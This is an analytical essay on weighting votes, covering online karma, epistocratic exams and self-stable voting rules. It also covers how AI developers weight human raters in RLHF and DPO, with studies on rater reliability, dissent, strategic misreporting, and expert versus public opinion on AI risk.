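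Vote strength therefore rises much more slowly than karma, which would do a lot to limit the larger camp's advantage. In the first round, each member of the larger camp receives about 31% more points than each member of the smaller one. Between 100 and 10,000 karma, a lead of that size adds at most one point to a member's vote strength. Even if every member of the larger camp had nine points and every member of the smaller camp eight, the larger camp would hold only 63% of the total vote strength.

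Slow growth does not make karma a good measure of competence. Karma is a running total, so someone who posts ten times as often and is equally well received gets ten times as much. It also reflects what other users liked, and they may have liked an argument because they already agreed with it. And it favours established users over newcomers, who may know more about a new subject. The stakes are usually low, since votes mainly affect which posts people see. An organisation that used karma to allocate money would give its members much more reason to trade votes.

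### Averaging many assigners

A group can also ask several people to assign each voter a weight, then average those weights. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that this can produce the optimal weights even if no single assigner knows any voter's true competence. It does so when the geometric mean of the assigners' estimates of each voter's odds of being right equals the true odds. For two estimates, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

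The specialist whom Jones consulted was right 75% of the time, so her odds of being right were 3 to 1. If one assigner puts her odds at 6 to 1 and another at 1.5 to 1, the geometric mean of their estimates is √(6 × 1.5) = 3. The corresponding log-odds weights are 1.79 and 0.41, which average 1.10, the correct weight.

This works only if the errors cancel. If the geometric mean is too high by a factor of α, the voter's weight is too high by ln α, however many assigners there are. Suppose one of Jones's interns is right 60% of the time, and every assigner estimates his odds of being right at twice their true value. His weight rises from 0.41 to 1.10, so he counts as much as the specialist.

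Assigners who judge voters by how often those voters agree with them cannot meet the condition exactly, because their estimates are all too close to one half. This usually does little harm, as the example of the five experts showed. Abramowitz and Mattei also admit that their conditions may often be unrealistic.

Shared error is the more serious problem. In the earlier three-voter example, an assigner gave a weight of 1.27 to an old schoolfellow who repeated the assigner's mistakes, and 0.49 to each of two better voters. Ten assigners from the same school would produce the same averages. Equally competent assigners who did not share the schoolfellow's errors would give him only 0.16. If seven of the ten assigners came from the school, his average would be 0.93, just less than the other two voters' combined 0.98. The group would then decide by simple majority and be right 83.2% of the time.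 With eight from the school, he would decide alone, and accuracy would fall to 60%.

A limit on each assigner's influence helps here too. If every assigner had the same number of points to distribute, nine assigners from the school would have to act together to put the schoolfellow in charge. Without the limit, one assigner could settle the outcome by handing out enormous scores. Abramowitz and Mattei simulated panels of ten assigners and five experts, and found that giving assigners equal budgets reduced accuracy very little.

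The choice of assigners therefore matters more than their number. Whoever chooses them has to find people who make different mistakes, which is harder to check than whether they come from different schools.

### Tests that the voters write

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi 2026) proposes that voters write the test that sets their weights. Each voter submits multiple-choice questions about the issue. Other voters review the questions for relevance, clarity, bias and accuracy, and the organisers discard questions with low ratings. Each voter then answers a random selection of the remaining questions, none of which they wrote or reviewed, and votes on the issue. The organisers convert the test scores into weights and count the weighted votes.

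A correct answer to a four-option question earns one point and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so pure guessing earns nothing on average. Someone who gets seven right and three wrong out of ten scores 7 − 1 = 6, or 0.6 of the maximum. With the simplest weights, a minimum score above zero means that nobody loses their vote entirely.

Manfredi considers three ways to turn scores into weights. The simplest uses the score itself. The second raises it to a power, which can widen or narrow the gaps between voters. The third resembles the log-odds weight and turns negative below 0.5. A person who gets six of ten right scores 0.47, so the third version would count her vote against the option she chose, even though she did more than twice as well as someone guessing. Manfredi recommends the other two for anyone who wants to avoid negative weights.

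His main theorem does not depend on how the organisers obtain the weights. Count a correct vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and scale the weights so that they average one. For a person of competence *p*, the expected value of a vote is 2*p* − 1. Weighting changes the electorate's average from E(2*p* − 1) to

E(2*p* − 1) + 2 Cov(*w*, *p*),

where E means the average and Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance between weight and competence. The covariance is positive if weight depends only on competence and more competent people never get less of it, as long as weights differ. The average vote then improves. Manfredi doesn't claim that group decisions always become more accurate, because concentrating weight on fewer people can also make the result more erratic. They did improve in the numerical examples he tried.

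The theorem assumes that scores track competence, and Manfredi leaves aside possible manipulation of the questions, the reviews or the answers. These omissions are important because someone could give her own camp the answers to questions her friends wrote. She could also write misleading questions to lower other people's scores, which would raise her relative weight without changing her own score.

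Biased reviewers could distort the test without cheating. Suppose each camp finds the other's questions slanted, so that a question assessed by five reviewers survives only if at least three of them belong to its writer's camp. With camps of 60% and 40%, the larger camp would write 76% of the surviving questions. If people answered 80% of their own camp's questions correctly and 60% of the other's, the larger camp would get 65% of the voting weight under the simplest version. Without this bias, it would get 62%.

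### An equal vote on what counts as competence

*What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme, 2019) describes Brennan's proposal for a council that could veto legislation and that anyone could join by passing a demanding exam. To reduce the risk of a biased exam, all citizens could have an equal vote on which competencies it should test.

This invites a regress objection. If citizens know too little to choose good laws, they may also know too little to choose a good test. If only competent people may vote on the test, someone must first decide who is competent, and someone else must decide who may make that decision. According to Vandamme, Brennan answers that the criteria of expertise are much easier to identify than the best experts. Most people can say that a surgeon's patients should have a low death rate, even if they could not rank the surgeons at their local hospital.

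The answer stops the regress if people are better at judging criteria than laws. A large electorate whose members were independently right 45% of the time about laws and 55% of the time about criteria would almost always choose the better criterion and the worse law. But the easy part of choosing a criterion is probably agreeing on it in the abstract. Nearly everyone would agree that voters should understand economics, but they would disagree about whether that means understanding the effects of tariffs or of unemployment. Brennan seems to accept something close to this. Landa and Pevnick's *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* quotes him as writing that restricted suffrage relies on a distinction all reasonable people can accept "in the abstract" but will disagree about in practice.

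Vandamme argues that a council would make better technical decisions only if citizens chose appropriate criteria, the exam measured them without adding new demographic biases, and the gains in competence outweighed the loss of different perspectives. He doubts all three, partly because nobody can say in advance which competencies complex political problems will require, but he grants them for the sake of argument. He also sets aside the question of who sets and marks the exam, though Louisiana's registrars showed why that matters.

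An equal vote on the criterion can still favour the majority. Suppose a camp with 60% of the voters chooses a test that 70% of its own members and 40% of the other camp would pass, and everyone who passes gets a second vote. The larger camp's share of the votes rises to 65%. Its members may sincerely think the test is the better one, just as people tend to define good leadership by their own strengths. But if the next vote on the criterion is also equal, the camp's share returns to 60% for that vote, so its extra votes can't help it choose the next test.

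### Rules that survive a vote under themselves

In 2004, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting rules people would keep if they used those same rules to decide. They called such rules self-stable. Their model concerns the size of the majority needed to pass a proposal, but the idea also applies to unequal votes.

Suppose 25 of 100 people have extra votes, and everyone votes out of self-interest on whether to abolish those extra votes. If the 25 have two votes each, they hold 50 of 125 votes, and the other 75 people can abolish the system. If they have four votes each, they hold 100 of 175 and can keep it indefinitely. Equal voting would also survive, because 75 people would reject a proposal to give the other 25 extra votes. Equal voting and the more unequal system can therefore both last, while the milder one can be voted out, so a system's survival is poor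 evidence that it works.

Barberà and Jackson concluded that using the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rules is dangerously simple, and that in some societies no such arrangement is self-stable. For weighted voting, the natural way to separate the two is to weight votes on ordinary decisions but count them equally when deciding whether to keep the weights. Brennan's proposal partly does this by giving citizens an equal vote on the criterion. The separation would be more complete if they could also vote to abolish the exam.

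### Whether everyone could accept the ranking

Even if a majority approves a criterion, the people who rank low under it might reasonably reject it. Estlund requires political arrangements to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He thinks unequal votes need extra justification because they place some people permanently under the rule of others. Vandamme observes that Estlund's acceptability requirement excludes schemes that give some voices more weight but might not exclude Brennan's council, perhaps because everyone can take the exam and help decide what it covers.

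Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, replies that an objection to a political system fails if it would also rule out every plausible alternative. He argues that Estlund's demographic objection also applies to democracy. The economist Bryan Caplan found that ordinary American voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealings with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. A reasonable person could think that these biases cancel out whatever wisdom a large electorate has. Mulligan doesn't have to show that they do, because Estlund's standard requires only that someone could reasonably think so.

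Estlund argues in defence that equal voting is the default and needs less justification. Mulligan thinks that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government at all. He also points out that unelected officials in American agencies already make binding rules for citizens who have little control over them.

Mulligan has a good answer to the demographic objection, but not to the objection that people will disagree about any ranking. Equal voting avoids that disagreement because it doesn't require anyone to say which citizens are more competent. Defenders of weighted voting can reply, as Landa and Pevnick note, that people, especially members of permanent minorities, also disagree about whether majority rule is fair. That weakens the objection, but someone who loses an equal vote can hope to persuade a few more people next time, whereas someone with a low weight also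 has to persuade the assigner.

Mulligan also wants a stricter standard, under which an objection is reasonable only if some evidence supports it. This seems right, but the same standard should apply to people who propose weights. He has admitted that he does not know whether his own voting scheme would improve results. He suggests that Louisiana's university professors might have passed more just laws than its voters did. At Oxford, most professors backed Peel and Gladstone, but other graduates defeated them, which suggests that much would depend on whether the criterion was a degree or a professorship.

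### Losers who had more supporters

Landa and Pevnick think the risk to social peace may be the hardest objection to answer. They draw on two theories of why politicians give up power after losing an election. In the first, the result shows how many people support each side, so the loser can see that resistance would be dangerous. In the second, a government that cancels an election reveals that it expected to lose, which encourages people to oppose it.

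But if 25 of 100 people have four votes each and the rest have one, a candidate can win 88 of the 175 votes with only 28 supporters, 20 of whom have four votes. The other 72 people support the loser. If the numbers are public, the loser knows that an uprising would have more supporters than the government. Landa and Pevnick add that the losing side would accept the result only if it trusted the people with extra votes to be well informed and public-spirited, which it probably would not.

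The danger depends on the stakes and on how far the weighted result departs from the headcount. Members of a research panel can resign if they dislike its weights, but citizens cannot easily leave a country. Milder weights would overturn the headcount less often and by smaller margins. If the 25 had two votes each, a candidate would need at least 38 supporters to win.

### Caps, appeals and expiry dates

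A cap on how much more weight one person can have than another limits bias even if nobody notices it, but the effect depends on how tight the cap is. In the two-camp example, a cap of two to one would change almost nothing, because unlimited points lead to about that ratio anyway. A cap of 1.5 to one would hold the larger camp to 69%, and 1.2 to one would hold it to 64%. A tight cap also reduces accuracy when the weights are right, as it would for Jones.

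Appeals are better suited to individual mistakes, such as a wrongly marked answer or a lost certificate. They do little about shared error, because an appeal judge who makes the same mistakes as the assigner will confirm the weight. They can even widen the gap between groups if one side appeals more often. Suppose a tenth of the members in each camp lose a vote through an error, and half of those affected in the larger camp appeal successfully but only a tenth in the smaller. Then 5% of the larger camp would still be missing a vote, compared with 9% of the smaller camp.

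An expiry date returns everyone to equal weight after a set time unless they earn more again. If this happened after every second round of ratings, the larger camp's share would peak at 70% instead of approaching 75%. It would still reach 66% after each reset, because people would favour their own camp again. Expiry also discards useful records. Jones would need dozens of cases with known outcomes to tell the specialist from an intern, so weights based on performance should probably last longer than those based on opinion.

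Landa and Pevnick doubt that regular retesting would be enough to justify unequal votes. They imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. Different people might hold power after each test, but citizens could still object to the test itself. An expiry date meets that objection better if the criterion expires along with the weights and can be renewed only by a vote in which everyone counts equally. Otherwise the people the criterion favoured could use their extra votes to renew it.

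## Weighting the human raters who train AI models

Raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train or test AI models, normally can't vote on how to weight each other's opinions, as members of a group can. The developer that pays them decides who takes part, whose work is good enough and how to combine their answers, so it acts as the assigner at every stage.

### From comparisons to a reward

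In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two or more responses to a prompt and raters say which is better. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which can score any response. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

If responses A and B have scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)). The gap between the scores is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers A. If four raters in five prefer A, a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, fits their votes. But if the developer records only the majority's choice, training keeps widening the gap as though all five had agreed. The same thing happens with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons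 without a reward model.

A developer can weight raters at three points. It can hire only some applicants, which gives everyone else a weight of zero. It can check raters against its own answers and drop those who differ too often. Or it can keep everyone's answers and weight them statistically.

### Raters who agree with the developer

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it selected raters partly by how often their answers matched those of its researchers. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the researchers used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also graded the responses that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

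A cut-off like this can turn away good raters. Suppose the researchers pick the better response 80% of the time. An applicant who picks it 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, agrees with them 74% of the time and fails. An applicant who is right only 70% of the time can agree with them 76% of the time and pass if she shares enough of their errors (a correlation of about 0.38).

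In the same year, Anthropic instead let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter raters by agreement. Its researchers discussed hard cases with raters in a shared chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independent judgement.

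Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often give incomplete reasons for their choice of raters, or none. The developers' papers he examines date from 2019 to 2022, so they are weak evidence of what those companies do now. Many public datasets don't record which rater gave which answer, so outsiders can't use them to work out how different weights would have changed the result.

### Three roles for raters

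Whether OpenAI's cut-off was a mistake depends on what its raters were for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who provide evidence and raters who have authority to decide. The table has four rows because it separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's opinions.

| Role | Example question | What could justify extra weight |
|---|---|---|
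| Extension of the developer | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Agreement with the developer |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Expertise |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from a song? | Making the sample more representative, or skill at judging what others think |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Fair representation, but not competence |

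Competence weights suit the first two roles, though competence means something different in each. A rater who extends the developer's judgement has to predict what the developer would say, so agreement with the developer directly measures competence. On that view, OpenAI was right to reject the applicant who agreed 74% of the time. But when a rater has to judge whether a dose is correct, testing for agreement with the developer has all the faults of judging voters by agreement.

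Raters with authority are more like legislators. They give the developer a reason to act because they are a random, representative group of the public, even if nobody can show that their answer is correct. If the developer dropped those who disagreed with it, the remaining raters would no longer be representative and would lose their authority. One could object that people the developer hires and instructs have no real authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. The comparison works only if the developer commits in advance to accepting unwelcome answers, and Coyne concedes that such consent is seldom explicit.

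Confusing these roles makes it easier for a developer to hide assignments that favour itself. A company could select raters who agree with its staff, then tell the public that independent experts or ordinary citizens had shaped its model. Coyne compares this to laundering, because responsibility for harmful outputs seems to move to the raters while the company keeps control.

Coyne recommends separate training procedures for separate kinds of question. Someone still has to sort the questions, and how they are sorted can decide which raters get more weight. Coyne grants that the election question has a factual answer, but he assigns it to authority because refusing to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A developer who saw it as purely factual could give election experts most of the weight.

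### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Statistical weighting usually treats raters' judgments as evidence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference and that some raters identify it more reliably than others.

1. Turn each rater's answer into a vote for one response, a vote for the other or a tie.
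2. Use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate the true preference in each comparison and each rater's error rates.
3. Give each rater a reliability score, which is their estimated accuracy averaged over the three possible true answers.
4. Label each comparison with its most probable true preference. If that is a tie, discard the comparison.
5. Measure how far reliable raters agree. Leaving out tie votes, let *P* be the share of the total reliability that backs one response. The agreement score is *s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*), which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote.
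6. Multiply the comparison's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, by ½(1 + tanh(*s*/λ)). The setting λ controls how quickly the multiplier rises with agreement.

Ordinary DPO gives a three-to-two vote the same weight as a unanimous one. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, this method instead multiplies the loss by 0.51 for a three-to-two vote and 0.88 for a unanimous one. The multiplier never falls below one half, so a unanimous vote counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

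Step 4 makes a bigger difference. Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Weighting the votes equally produced ties in about 12% of comparisons in each dataset. The new method found ties in 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, and removed them all from training.

The researchers trained two small language models with DPO and two of its variants, and measured how often their responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model on automatic benchmarks. Reliability weighting raised 32 of the 36 win rates, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered the other four. The largest gains came with a variant called SimPO, which had performed badly on HelpSteer2 without weighting, lowering one model's win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. With reliability weighting, that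 win rate fell only to 25.6%.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are win rates for one of the models after DPO training on MultiPref.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Without loss multipliers | 37.5% | 45.4% |

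Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimates. However, these estimates both identify trustworthy raters and remove contested comparisons, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The HelpSteer2 dataset is of little use for separating them because it does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the ratings listed in the same position as one person's.

An individual's score can also be wrong. On MultiPref most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues found that the very low ones belonged mainly to people who had rated few comparisons. A new rater could therefore seem incompetent only because there is too little data on them.

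### Weighting single comparisons

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1, without using raters' identities. A weight of 1 means trusting the rater's answer, ½ means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it.

The developer first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weight of comparisons where the model strongly disagrees with the rater. All other comparisons keep a weight of 1. The developer then trains the model further with the new weights and repeats the process. The model being trained therefore sets the weights, based on how closely each rater's answer agrees with its own.

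To test the method, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the answers in a set of 19,852 comparisons. A reward model then judged whether each resulting model gave better responses than a baseline trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered answers. With 30% of the answers reversed, the model trained with ordinary DPO beat the baseline 34.5% of the time, and the model trained with the new method beat it 55.1% of the time. A rival method that also corrects individual comparisons did about as well on average.

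The method flagged about 30% of the reversed answers and 11 to 13% of the unaltered ones. Because unaltered answers were more common, they made up between half and three quarters of the flagged answers. The method improved the model even though it was not good at identifying which answers were wrong.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that if four people in five would prefer one response, any method of judging from a single answer whether somebody reversed it will be wrong at least 20% of the time, assuming reversed and genuine answers are equally likely beforehand. An honest answer from the one person in five who prefers the other response looks the same as a reversed answer.

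### Telling careless raters from dissenting ones

Suppose ten raters compare pairs of responses. In half the pairs, one response is plainly better and everyone chooses it. The other pairs each contain a cautious response and a frank one, and seven raters always prefer the cautious one while three always prefer the frank one. If Huang and colleagues' method takes the majority's choice as the true preference, each of the three dissenters gets a reliability score of about 50%, the same as someone who tossed a coin for every pair.

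The error rates in Dawid and Skene's method don't help here, because they show only how often a rater wrongly chose the first response or the second. If the responses are in random order, a rater's preference for frank responses looks like random error.

Reliability weighting also makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. With equal weights, the cautious response has 70% of the raters' weight, and the loss is multiplied by 0.56. If the dissenters count half as much as the others, these figures rise to 82% and 0.66, so the contested pairs move the model further towards the majority's preference.

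The method that weights single comparisons uses even less information. It does not take into account that the same three people keep choosing the frank response, so it also cannot distinguish a careless answer from a dissenting one. A large minority may still be fairly safe, because a model trained on a seven-to-three split should learn only a mild preference, and mild disagreement does not change the weights. A view held by 5% of raters is at greater risk. The experiment does not test this, because the answers it reversed were chosen at random and so resemble carelessness more than dissent.

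In the voting records, the three dissenters agree with each other on every pair, whereas three people tossing coins would all agree on only a quarter of them. Neither method uses this pattern, but a developer could look for groups like this before deciding that any rater is unreliable.

### Evidence that disagreement is real

Raters can have real disagreements about hate speech, because people draw the line between offensive and hateful language in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed 20,148 posts that three raters had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed about nearly half the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts that the researchers examined, every rater had chosen either hateful or offensive, so they disagreed only about how serious the offence was.

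Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps to test whether they disagreed through carelessness. If two raters disagreed because one had misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. Yet when one rater labelled a post hateful and the other labelled it offensive, their highlights overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed (58.6% and 56.8% on average, not a statistically significant difference). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

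This is moderately good evidence against misreading. It doesn't rule out carelessness, since a rater in a hurry could highlight the obvious slur and then choose a label without much thought. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences from noise, and the dataset has no information about the raters' backgrounds.

They also trained three language classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and one that learned to imitate 106 individual raters and averaged the results. All three matched the majority label on 80 to 83% of the posts that raters agreed about, but only 55 to 58% of the others. Scores on disputed posts are lower partly because the scoring treats the majority's label as correct. The classifiers' confidence is more informative. Discarding the minority's labels made the first classifier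 overconfident. When it mislabelled a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its confidence averaged 71%, compared with 50% for the one that imitated individuals.

Other disagreements arise because a question has several good answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants each marked three responses as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why.

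In 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two participants. A procedure that kept only the most popular response would have discarded the others. But chance could account for this figure, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and doing so at random would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of the prompts. Everyone accepted at least two responses in 21.5% of the prompts, only slightly more than the 18% expected by chance.

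The participants' reasons are more persuasive. On using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business custom, because it explained something the first did not. This differs from the case of the three dissenters, since the same people accepted both responses. Chua and colleagues show mainly that asking for a single winner can hide agreement. Better weights would not fix that, because a developer who asks only for a winner never collects the information.

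### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between raters is noise, and equal weights don't filter it out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave zero to an equivalent request with different wording. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

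Self-consistency is a better test of carelessness than agreement, because it does not use the majority as its standard. It identifies raters who choose at random without penalising those who always prefer frank responses. The test requires showing raters some items more than once, which costs money, but a small sample of repeats may be enough to find the most careless raters.

Weighting by consistency is still not neutral. In the dataset on harm, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who did this would probably get a stricter model, and a developer who already wanted one might be more easily persuaded to weight by consistency. The test may also favour severe raters, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is never inconsistent.

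Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better models. They also point out that consistent raters may still understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent and still disagree, and clearer instructions would help more than weights.

### Raters who misreport to gain influence

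Bad faith can do more damage than carelessness. Suppose three raters each identify the better response 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two raters who choose at random lowers this to 82.4%. If the two new raters instead always deliberately choose the worse response, it falls to 51.2%. Defenders of weighting can reasonably say that equal votes protect raters who act in bad faith as well as honest dissenters.

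*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies subtler misreporting. In its model, each rater reports a probability that one response is better, and the developer averages the reports. A rater who wants to pull the average towards his own opinion can exaggerate. If he believes the probability is 0.7 and nine others report 0.5, an honest report gives an average of 0.52, while a report of 1 gives 0.55. Raters who can only choose the better response cannot exaggerate in this way.

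A common remedy is to use the median report instead of the average, since one extreme report barely moves the median. In this model, however, raters want the developer to use their own report, so they try to guess the median and may all report the same arbitrary number.

Hao and Duan propose adjusting the weights after each round, once the developer learns which responses its customers preferred. The developer multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α*E*, where *E* is the average squared error of that rater's reports and α is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. As with forecasters, squared error gives raters who want weight a reason to report what they believe. Hao and Duan prove that the developer's average loss per round approaches that of the best single rater, whereas with simple averaging it can stay higher indefinitely.

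The adjustment can be slow. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. After ten rounds, a rater with an average squared error of 0.1 would have only 1.2 times the weight of someone who always reported 50%. After 100 rounds, which would take almost two years if rounds were weekly, the rater would have about six times the weight. Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated raters with randomly generated opinions.

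Their proof also assumes that raters care only about their total weight. Like the expert with shares in a dam builder, a rater who cares about one topic could earn weight by answering honestly on the others and then misreport on that one. Screening raters by their agreement with researchers gives those who want to keep their jobs a reason to guess what the researchers would say. This is useful if the raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but it stops their answers from being independent evidence.

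Hao and Duan use customers' preferences as the standard, rather than the developer's own answers. That is sensible for questions of style, where customers know what they like. But on medical questions, a doctor who marked down a reassuring but dangerous response would have less influence whenever customers preferred to be reassured.

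## Weighting stakeholders, experts and AI judges in safety decisions

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. That decision combines several factual questions with a judgement about how much risk other people should have to bear, and votes on each part call for a different kind of weight.

| Question | What could earn extra weight | Who usually assigns it | What the assigner could gain |
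|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice carry out a cyberattack? | Accuracy on tests with known results | The developer, or an evaluator it hires | An earlier release, or repeat business |
| How likely is a disaster in the next five years? | A forecasting record, if the skill carries over | Whoever picks the experts | A forecast that suits its policy |
| Did the model respond safely in 10,000 test conversations? | Agreement with careful human checks | The developer, which picks the AI judge | A better test score |
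| How much risk is acceptable, and to whom? | Being affected, but not competence | Whoever decides whom to consult | Apparent public consent |

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary self-governance by leading developers and regulation aimed at them have driven efforts to manage many AI risks. The company that profits from a release therefore often chooses the people and tools that assess it. Even sincere staff will tend to trust evaluators who share their confidence in the safeguards.

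### Separating the forecast from the limit

Suppose three specialists and nine members of the public vote on whether to release a model. The specialists put the chance of a serious accident at 2% and would accept up to 5%. The members of the public put it at 6% and would accept up to 3%. With equal votes, release loses 9 to 3. If each specialist has four votes, release wins 12 to 9.

Now suppose the public would accept only 1%. Both votes come out as before, because a vote for or against release does not show how much risk the voter would tolerate. The group can solve this by asking separately how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. If the specialists have earned extra weight on the forecast, the group can use their 2% and compare it with the public's limit. The model passes if the limit is 3% and fails if it is 1%. The weighted vote releases it in both cases, because the extra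 votes give more weight to the specialists' tolerance for risk as well as to their knowledge.

Coyne shows how the wording of a question can separate evidence from decisions. People give evidence when asked whether, "given what you know", a statement is true, and make a decision when asked whether the system should be able to produce it.

The separation is never complete, because somebody has to define the harm before anyone can forecast it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic results within five years. They counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which, taken literally, equates one death with $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million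 deaths than to one million. They also left harm to animals and AI systems out of the scale. Even an honest forecast on this scale therefore depended on the researchers' judgement about which harms matter and how much.

### How AI specialists and the public differ

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts.

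| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

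The public has not become more hopeful since then. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 71% expected fewer jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. These newer surveys covered only the public, so they can't show whether the gap has widened.

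People who work on AI know more about what it can do and are also more likely to profit from it. Both the knowledge and the interest come from the same training and job, so using a criterion such as "works in AI" to weight votes gives extra weight to both. Experts who expect to benefit personally may well be right, but that does not mean a cashier would benefit too.

Self-interest does not explain all of the experts' answers. Most of them lacked confidence in AI companies, and 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. But 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Company staff may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or may find it uncomfortable to distrust their employer. People who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them. Whatever the reason, whoever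 sets the weights could get a majority on either side by choosing where to look for experts.

The mix of men and women among the experts also affects the result. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, so roughly three quarters of the experts must have been men. Counting men and women equally would lower it to about 50%, removing about six points of the 39-point gap with the public's 17%. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 conferences. It did not weight their answers, because nobody has definitive figures for the whole population of AI experts.

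The conflict of interest is clearer on questions about what developers should be allowed to do. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Of the practitioners, 31% agreed that companies should be able to train models on publicly available work without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners may understand better how hard it is to get permission from millions of authors, but Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may also gain pay or promotion from faster research.

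The researchers recruited a small, non-random sample through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. They also removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below the middle of a five-point scale, so selection depended partly on confidence. Most of the remaining practitioners still opposed training without consent. But giving each of them five votes would raise support for it in the combined group from 11% to about 21%, even though technical knowledge gives nobody a better claim to decide this question.

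### Forecasting records and long-term risk

AI specialists are sometimes the more pessimistic group. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups barely changed their views over four months of discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments.

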